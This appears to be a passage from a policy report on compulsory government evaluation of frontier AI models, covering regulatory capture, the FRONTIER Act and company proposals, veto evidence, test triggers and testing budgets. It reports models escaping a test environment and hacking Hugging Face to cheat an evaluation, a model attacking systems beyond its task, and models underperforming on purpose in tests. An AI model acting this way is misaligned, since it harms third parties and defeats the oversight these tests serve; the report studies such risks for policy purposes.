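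How much the delay hinders attackers depends on which other models they can get. The letter may be right that many models can find flaws and demonstrate them. Exploiting the flaws is harder, and Kimi K3, for instance, fell well short of the strongest models at this in CAISI's July test. A month's delay to a model that makes such attacks much easier would therefore deny attackers a capability they can't download elsewhere. If a model only matches what is already available, the delay would mostly hurt defenders.

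### Would large companies gain?

Economists have long suspected that regulation can serve the companies it is supposed to control, because rules that keep new firms and products out of a market can raise the profits of the firms already in it. The economist Marc T. Law describes this theory, which goes back to George Stigler's 1971 work.

Fixed costs are one way this could happen in AI. Suppose that preparing a model for government testing, including staff, security work and computing, costs $5 million whatever the company's size. That would be 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 1 per cent for one with $500 million and 10 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. The FDA evidence fits this pattern. Rogers found that smaller and less experienced firms accounted for much of the innovation that followed lighter device regulation, and smaller American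 drug companies had largely stopped discovering new medicines by the 1970s.

Familiarity with officials can help a developer as much as money can. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company with a stream of new products has a strong incentive to behave well with its regulator, because a good reputation can make approval faster and more likely. A large developer can also hire former officials and learn from each test how to prepare for the next, while a newcomer is submitting its first model. The unpublished American framework adds to the newcomer's disadvantage, because officials have briefed the leading developers on details that a newcomer can't read.

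High thresholds currently spare most small companies these costs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and the heavier duties in the three state laws apply only above thresholds for both training compute and revenue. If a testing law used the same limits, its direct costs would fall only on the largest developers. For now, that answers much of the objection that compulsory evaluation would protect large companies.

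Exempting models below a threshold will do less over time to stop compulsory evaluation from favouring large companies. Carpenter and Ezell expect the rising cost of training to favour a few large companies, but note that more efficient methods and cheap improvements to existing models could let smaller organisations build powerful systems. These organisations would be less able to cope with rigorous testing and reporting. A company might also keep its next model just below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger rival that already has a compliance department.

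A start-up that raises enough money for one very large training run could cross a compute threshold before it has many customers. If it spends $20 million a month, a 30-day wait uses up $20 million of its investors' money before the new model earns anything, on top of the cost of preparing for the evaluation. An established rival still has revenue from its older models during the wait. Exempting companies with low revenue would spare the start-up, but its model would be just as dangerous as the same model from a large company.

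Governments could reduce the burden without exempting models by paying for the tests, publishing the technical requirements well in advance and helping companies prepare their first submission. A compute threshold gives a start-up some warning, because the start-up knows how large a training run it is planning. Under the classified benchmark in the June order, it may not find out whether its model is covered until after training.

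### The regulator that relied on Boeing

Regulation can benefit a company by keeping competitors out. It can also benefit a company when the regulator comes to depend on that company to do the regulating, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft design, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer carry out certification tasks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but they are paid by the manufacturer.

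Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The version that entered service could act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed. Two aircraft crashed after faulty readings triggered the software, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had serious failings.

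Although certification had taken about five years, the regulator still didn't understand a late change. A government AI evaluation could fail in the same way if officials mainly checked the developer's own tests, or if company engineers decided which changes were important enough to mention. Both are more likely if the agency lacks expert staff. To avoid this, government testers need to run some of their own tests on the version that will be released, and the developer needs a clear duty to tell them about later changes.

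Delegating work to the developer helps meet the other economic objections, because it is quicker and cheaper and suits a start-up that can't wait a month. But it also gives up much of the independence that was the reason for testing.

### Models that people can download

Castro argues that restricting American developers won't stop progress elsewhere, and that determined criminals will be able to get similar abilities from open-weight models released abroad. He compares this to encryption, where restricting the main American providers would do little to keep it from people who really want it.

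Governments can test an open-weight model after its release without a law requiring it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. If the results are bad, officials can warn the public and tell software companies what to repair, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A legal duty to test open-weight models is therefore most valuable before release, but governments can enforce it only against developers within their jurisdiction.

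The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, but delaying an American one by a month might encourage users to choose a Chinese model instead. A short test focused on the few dangers serious enough to justify keeping the weights private would reduce that risk.

UK AISI and CAISI estimated in 2026 that open models were only about four to eight months behind closed ones. If all American companies delayed their releases by 30 days and Chinese developers didn't, the gap between public releases would shrink by about a month. The American companies' lead in research would not necessarily shrink, because they could keep developing new models during the tests.

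The gap also limits how long a good test can protect people. If officials find a dangerous ability in a closed model and its developer adds strong filters, an open model without effective filters may have the same ability half a year later. Those months are still useful, because tests of closed models show governments early what anyone may soon be able to download, and software companies can repair the flaws that such models are good at finding. Castro wants much more effort put into securing software, and early testing would show where to begin.

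### Can market access reach developers abroad?

A country can require foreign companies to submit their models as a condition of selling there. The EU already applies its AI Act this way to providers based anywhere in the world. The objection is that developers may keep their best models out of a demanding market.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven per cent of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, though the Act's powers over general-purpose models weren't enforceable during the period.

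So regulation does sometimes keep a product out of a market, but these companies released most of their models in Europe anyway. Delays have also become less common. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the world's highest-ranked model, whereas no publicly released model reached them late in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own rules. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, just after GovAI's data ended, supports that view.

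The four companies in the study are all American and earn a lot of money in Europe. A Chinese developer with few European customers would lose less by staying out of the market. If it releases its weights publicly, people in the EU can download the model even if the company never sells it there. Governments can still stop public bodies from using such a model and make it harder for businesses to buy products built on it. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. These measures could put commercial pressure on a developer to cooperate, but they would have little effect on a criminal with a copy of the weights.

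Strict rules in one country can also drive development to another. Carpenter and Ezell warn that places with lighter requirements might attract laboratories and data centres. They think common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for medicines because AI's harms can spread across borders. But they also describe how European drug regulators, which long accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did, moved towards the American standard. Many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. That change took decades, far longer than the months that separate open models from closed ones.

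## Should the government be able to block a model it has evaluated?

Most American proposals would give the government either the job of testing frontier models or the power to block them, but not both. OpenAI wants compulsory government tests but would let developers decide whether to release their models. Anthropic's proposal and the main House bill would let the government block a dangerous model but leave the testing to private organisations. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to combining the two, because it would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

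### The main proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for Congress in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint, dated 2 June, would make CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once the agency has enough expertise and capacity. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. By October the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill based on it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

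In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill includes an emergency power to suspend models.

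Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill in September, Stan (2026) reported in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025.

| | Who is covered | Who tests | What the developer hands over | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
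| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models; no threshold given | CAISI | The model and its safeguards; form of access left open | Before public release |
| Anthropic framework and draft bill | Framework: over 10²⁵ FLOP, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Private evaluators | Its most capable models, unredacted reports and answers to questions | Regularly, but not before each release |
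| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for bigger companies | Private organisations with a federal licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | At least every six months |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | In dispute | No public text | No public text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and other details on request | Before deployment |

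The proposals differ just as much in what happens after a bad result.

| | What a bad result triggers | Who can review the decision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI recommends fixes; the developer publishes the findings and its response | Nothing to review, since CAISI can't block | Company proposal |
| Anthropic framework and draft bill | Commerce can ask a court to suspend the model | A federal judge decides before any suspension | Company draft, not a bill before Congress when it came to light in October |
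| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict the model | The Secretary first, then a federal court | In two House committees; sponsors are rewriting it |
| Senate draft | The government could block certain models | A federal court | In negotiation in September, with no public text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No automatic ban | The ordinary courts | In the Senate; not passed |

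The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets out the clearest duty to submit a model. It would bar developers from deploying a system without taking part in the Energy Department's programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. But release wouldn't depend on the evaluation results. The department would use them to advise Congress on a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

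### How the thresholds work

Anthropic's compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The Act has three tiers. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

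Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that large developers need to show only that they comply with a framework, while very large ones must show that their practices are adequate. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

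The department could raise the thresholds but couldn't lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, the law wouldn't cover those models until Congress amended it. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

### What testing does without a veto

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to make them. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that hadn't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That gives developers who want government customers a reason to take part, but it wouldn't stop agencies from using a system that did badly in its evaluation.

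The Institute for Security and Technology calls this arrangement a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". It thinks disclosure and later liability would be enough for most of what OpenAI's plan covers, but not for catastrophes, because neither would stop a release that testers warned against.

Publicity puts pressure on companies, since few developers would want to announce that they're releasing a model that helps amateurs make nerve agents. But test results are rarely that clear. When UK AISI found that Astra attacked systems outside its task, OpenAI could point to the filters on the public version. Officials may also have to redact the details that would persuade readers that a weapons finding is serious.

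Liability has a different limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and releasing its model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected cost to the developer is at most $50 million. If the release is worth $200 million to the developer, it gains on average by going ahead, while the public loses.

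OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. The institute notes that the blueprint doesn't specify what standard of care a developer would have to meet or who could sue. Even liability rules that were generous to victims couldn't undo deaths.

### What if the testers miss their deadline?

OpenAI would let a developer release its model if CAISI didn't finish evaluating it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that more models would then be released untested whenever developers submitted many at once.

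Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs 20 days to test a model, and the law allows 30 days. CAISI can test two models that arrive together, but if four arrive together, the teams finish two on day 20 and can't finish the others until day 40. Those two models can launch on day 30, before testing is finished. Such crowding does happen, as in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five models between them. A developer that expected a bad result could also deliberately submit its model during a busy week.

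The institute suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, ten more days would be enough to test all four models. The extension would need a fixed end date, or an agency could block a model by never finishing its evaluation, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent.

A missed deadline matters more when the testers can block a model. Both OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act let a developer release its model if the testers miss their deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, the public would lose the findings, but the company could have released the model whatever the testers found. Under the Act, the public would also lose the chance to stop the release. It is therefore more important for a law that lets testers block a model to allow deadline extensions than it is for OpenAI's plan.

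### How much evidence should a veto require?

Officials with a veto can act before anyone gets hurt, but they'll sometimes block a model that would have been harmless. Let q be the probability, after a bad test, that releasing the model would lead to a catastrophe. Let H be the harm from that catastrophe, and B the benefit the public loses if officials block a harmless model. Blocking is worthwhile when

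qH > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B / (B + H).

Blocking a model can make sense even when it will probably do no harm. If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as losing the model, officials should block the model once the probability of catastrophe passes 1 per cent.

However, officials may not weigh a model's risks and benefits as the public would. People will blame an agency that allows a model that kills thousands, but hardly anyone will notice a useful product that never appeared. If the agency gives the harm ten times as much weight as the public does, its threshold for blocking a model drops to about 0.1 per cent. It would then block a model with a 0.5 per cent risk, even though the public would be better off with it.

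An agency can also be biased against blocking models. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Officials who mostly want American developers to stay ahead of China might give too little weight to the harm and never use the veto.

No test measures q directly. A test can show that a model can find a route into a protected network, but officials still have to estimate how many people would try to use that ability, whether the filters would stop them and whether other models already offer it. Two honest experts could look at the same test score and give estimates of q that differ by a factor of ten.

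A short suspension needs less evidence than a permanent ban. If it lasts a quarter of the model's useful life, and the developer can fix the problem in that time, the public loses only a quarter of B. With the figures above, the threshold falls from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. This supports letting officials act quickly on preliminary evidence, as long as they must soon produce stronger evidence.

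### Could officials use it to punish a company?

The Fable 5 directive shows why companies worry about letting the government block models. The FRONTIER Act would have required more of the Commerce Secretary. An emergency order under the bill must describe the conduct that creates the risk, give at least a preliminary basis for acting, and state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must explain how. Congress must receive a copy within three days.

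But the developer would have to wait for court review. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, holds the hearing and must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary, who issued the order, is also in charge of deciding whether the government has shown this.

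Under the FRONTIER Act, courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would consider whether the evidence had justified it. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar one could start and finish without ordinary judicial review. However, the Secretary couldn't repeat a provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

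The requirement for technical evidence is also weak. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who has published none can issue the order without an assessment. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and must consult but can overrule.

One clause would protect companies by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the military-intelligence concern that Commerce cited in its letter about Fable 5. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill would bar every other department, agency and officer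 from suspending a model, which sounds harder to evade.

### Judges and fixed grounds

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. This would make it much harder to use suspensions for political retaliation, because the government would have to convince someone who doesn't work for the president. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after what happened to Fable 5, but so does any developer that might fall out with a future administration.

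Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders very quickly in an emergency, normally for up to 14 days, which weakens the usual objection that going through a court is too slow. Anthropic's framework also suggests fast-tracked lawsuits, or provisional remedies that end unless a court upholds them within a set period. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem. Few judges can tell whether a cyber test was realistic, and some of the evidence may be classified. A written report from an independent evaluator would give the judge better evidence than competing statements from Commerce and the company.

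CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is clearly weaker on the power to stop a model, because the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later.

Both bills fix the grounds for a veto, so an official couldn't lawfully use either one to block a chatbot for its politics. Both use the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

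Both bills also require the risk to be "imminent", but the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which hardly narrows it. A model that can help make a pathogen may never be used by anyone who wants to make one. If courts read "imminent" strictly, the government could seldom act on a test result before release, while a loose reading would give the Secretary something close to a general power over launches. Congress could avoid much of this problem by tying the power to specific findings, for example that testers had confirmed a listed ability and got past the safeguards within a stated number of hours.

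One option in Anthropic's framework is stricter. The agency could act only if the developer had failed to publish the required documents, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or a risk assessment or evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own view of the risk. This would prevent officials from acting on an invented danger, but it would also prevent them from acting on classified information the evaluator hadn't seen. Their access to such information is one of the main reasons to involve government experts.

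The framework also proposes that the agency treat equally capable models alike. Such a rule might have forced Commerce to explain why it suspended Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. The FRONTIER Act has no such explicit rule, but a company could still raise unequal treatment in court, because judges reviewing a final order would ask whether it was arbitrary.

### Time limits and partial bans

A final order under the FRONTIER Act expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding on the current facts. This expiry is a useful protection against a slow or timid agency, which could keep a model off the market by doing nothing if the law required approval.

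The developer could still suffer heavy losses. A 45-day provisional order followed by one final order would keep a model off the market for up to 135 days, longer than a four-month lead over rivals. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Instead of blocking a model entirely, the Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or make access depend on specified safeguards. Suppose testers found that a model could break into industrial control systems. An order could let software companies use it to find flaws while keeping it from the public, or require a working filter before general release. The public would lose less than under a full block, and by the reasoning above the government would need less evidence to justify the order.

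Staged release can allow political favoritism. If officials choose who gets the model early, they can reward companies they like almost as easily as they could use a full veto to punish companies they dislike. Publishing the selection criteria would help, as would letting the developer propose the list of early recipients.

An open-weight model's restricted stage has to come before its weights are released. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, since releasing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report. An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order excluded them, later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, so it wouldn't apply to others who had already downloaded a copy.

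### Private testers with a government veto

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the independent verification organisation. The organisation must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and it sends its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. This makes it hard for the developer to hide a bad finding or for the government to ignore one without the public noticing.

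The organisation has an incentive to be careful because it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. It has less to fear from lawsuits, because the bill makes it immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may persuade new firms to enter the business, but it leaves the Commerce Department to do much of the policing.

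Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", where developers hire the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases and consider paying them from a common fund. Under the draft bill, as CNA describes it, developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Illinois has the same rule for its auditors, and both rules leave room for evaluator shopping.

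The Institute for Security and Technology questions the need for private evaluators. Governments usually license outside assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves, as with FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud services. With only about five frontier labs, government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent of the companies, and they would be closer to the classified data. The institute accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of government and private testing would then be reasonable.

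Government testers can come under pressure too, as CAISI did in 2026. A Commerce Secretary who controls both the testers and the veto could influence the finding and then act on it. Private evaluators make that harder, but only if the veto depends on what they find. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to report imminent dangers, but it lets the Secretary issue an order without such a report.

Neither bill makes a developer wait for an evaluator before launching a model. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators must report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermines an earlier finding. A company could release a model just after one report and replace it before the next. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a major change, but it would have to know about the new model in time.

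The proposals would work better together. Government experts could test the model before release, as OpenAI suggests, with a short extension if they ran out of time. If they confirmed one of a few listed dangers, Commerce could hold the model back for a week or two while it asked a judge for a longer suspension. The judge would see the evaluation and the developer's reply. This would let the government act on its own findings without giving the same officials the final decision. A determined administration could still misuse the short hold for political purposes or rely on other laws.

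### What Congress might pass

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced. As introduced, the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including any requirement that developers give outsiders access to a model, its weights or its source code for evaluation. If it passed in that form, California couldn't make submission compulsory on its own.

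That part is changing. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors hadn't published the full text by the end of November.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. It could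 also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends and is also drafting a bill on testing.

In the Senate talks, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a power to block models and a duty of care, which would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts to test models, but the negotiators hadn't settled who would run the tests, Stan reported.

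Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

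## Which models would be tested, when, and with what resources?

Any testing law has to define which models it covers before anyone has tested them, so legislators have mostly relied on training compute. Belfield adds that a compute threshold spares smaller organisations, and that a company rich enough to exceed it can usually afford to comply.

### What should trigger a test?

In 2024, Belfield expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs, and that each would do one or two a year. He also expected governments to raise the compute threshold over time. If they don't, it will cover more and more ordinary models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a model like GPT-4, which is now several generations old. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

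A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, so a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss models with that ability. A company that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a mediocre model inefficiently would still have to submit it. Belfield acknowledges that his approach depends on capability continuing to follow compute, and that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it.

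Company size is easy to check from published accounts, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A revenue threshold alone would cover every minor model from Google and miss a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold a product. The American state laws therefore combine revenue with compute.

Measured capability is closest to what officials care about, but they can measure it only by testing the model. The June 2026 executive order relies on a classified benchmark for hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens. A fixed score also becomes outdated as models improve. UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises went from impossible to mostly solvable for the best model in about a year. A threshold that picked out only the best model in 2025 could soon cover dozens.

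Sexton wants the law to define frontier models by training volume and capability. If a model has to meet both conditions, an efficient model with dangerous skills can fall outside the definition because its training used too little compute. If either condition is enough, officials have to measure the skills of many models below the compute threshold.

A two-step trigger would avoid much of this difficulty. Any developer above a fairly low compute threshold would notify the government and let it run a short set of automated tests. Officials would carry out a full evaluation only if the model scored close to the most capable models already tested. They would also need the power to require developers to submit a smaller model if a customer or whistleblower provided evidence of a dangerous ability. The short tests would sometimes underestimate a model, especially if it underperformed on purpose,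 so officials should also pick a few low-scoring models at random for full evaluation.

### When does an update need a new test?

In its blueprint for Congress, OpenAI calls for "clear thresholds" for re-testing later versions of a model but doesn't propose any, as the annotated copy from the Institute for Security and Technology shows. OpenAI wants to keep releasing improvements in small steps, which it couldn't do if each one required another month of testing.

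The amount of extra training is a poor guide to which updates matter. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay by the researcher David Janků, cites experiments in which a few harmful training examples were enough to get past a model's safeguards, for as little as $200. It also cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that new software around a model can give it dangerous abilities such as deception and hacking. A law based only on compute would miss both kinds of change.

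Changes to a model's safeguards or customers also affect its risk. If a company offered the public a version with relaxed safeguards, such as Mythos 5.1, the risk would be very different even if the weights were identical to those officials had tested.

Developers could rerun an agreed set of automated tests on every update and send officials the scores. The government would test the model again if its scores clearly rose, its safeguards weakened, it gained powerful new tools or it was released much more widely. Each automated test would need far more than ten attempts to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Developers could release urgent security fixes immediately, with any testing afterwards.

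Janků also anticipates agents that keep learning while people use them. Such an agent might change gradually without its developer releasing a new version, so officials would have to test it at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

### Is release the right moment?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. A rule that applied only at product launch would not have addressed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

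Developers may also use a model internally for months before they release it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article noting that Anthropic has handed a growing share of its development work to AI. A model doing this work may have access to the company's code and computers, so it could do damage even if no customer ever used it. Somebody could also steal it. CFG cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as an example of how a model can spread without its developer's full safety checks.

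Testing could start while a model is still in training. Belfield proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe. Independent evaluators would then test the model as training progressed. If they tested it at 10²⁵ FLOP and again each time the compute doubled, they would run four tests before it reached 10²⁶. A high score would give the developer time to improve its security before training finished, but a low score would mean little, because a half-trained model may not yet follow instructions or use tools well.

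Testing a model before internal use could catch dangers to the company itself, but the law would have to define when internal use begins. That could be when staff outside the development team first use the model for ordinary work, or when the developer first connects it to the internet or the company's own code. Neither definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, since the models were in a test environment that was supposed to be secure. Inspecting that environment before the test began would have been more likely to prevent the attack.

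A 30-day wait before internal use could also slow a developer down more than the same wait before release. If the company uses each model to help build the next one, it loses a month of that help each time, and the delays add up. Officials could shorten the wait by only checking the company's containment and running short tests at this stage, leaving the full evaluation until later.

Just before release, the model and its safeguards are nearly final, so officials can test what customers will get. This is also the last chance to act before an open-weight developer publishes its weights. But some problems appear only when many people use a model. CFG recalls that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing. Tests after release can examine new methods of attack and check whether the company has changed the model.

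Sexton wants evaluations to continue throughout development and after release. OpenAI also sees limits to a single test, and its blueprint would add periodic assessments by certified private organisations, covering internal use, security and monitoring. If a government can run only one full test per model, the weeks before release are the best time to test how customers could misuse it. Checks for the risk of theft or escape need to happen earlier, but they can focus on the developer's security instead of repeating the full test.

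### How many tests can officials run?

Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and officials test each model for 30 days. The average number under test at any time is

models per year × days per test ÷ 365 = 30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5.

A body that can run two 30-day tests at once can complete about 24 a year, so about six of the 30 models have to wait or go untested. If they wait, a developer submitting a model at the end of the first year would face a backlog of nearly three months before its test started, and the queue would keep growing. If the law sets a deadline instead, some models will launch without a complete test.

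The workload depends heavily on the rules for triggers, timing and re-testing:

| Rule for the 30 models | Days of testing per year | Average number under test |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day test each | 900 | 2.5 |
| A 10-day screening each, then a 30-day test for ten of them | 600 | 1.6 |
| One 30-day test each, plus a 10-day re-test | 1,200 | 3.3 |
| A 30-day test before internal use and another before release | 1,800 | 4.9 |

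Of these options, a body with two testing teams could keep up only with screening. It would still need some spare capacity, because developers often release models at about the same time.

Three teams could handle one 30-day test per model. If each team needed 12 specialists, the total would be 36 people, not counting managers, lawyers and staff to develop new tests. The think tank IFP estimated in May 2026 that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the three teams would cost $12.6 million a year.

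### What the testers have now

News reports give CAISI's budget as either $10 million or $15 million, and IFP attributes the difference to temporary funding. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million in regular funding for the 2026 financial year. The agency also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which adds about $5 million a year.

The three teams in the example would use most of the $15 million and cost more than CAISI's regular funding. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the total to $27 million, close to the $26 million IFP thinks a limited version of the agency needs. IFP estimates that doing everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million. That includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field, so a budget that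 covers only running the tests would be far too small.

Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. He notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act called for the same amount. In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill from Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

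UK AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts UK AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and says the British government provided £240 million in 2025, which presumably covers several years. The annual figure is consistent with the roughly eight-to-one gap reported in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

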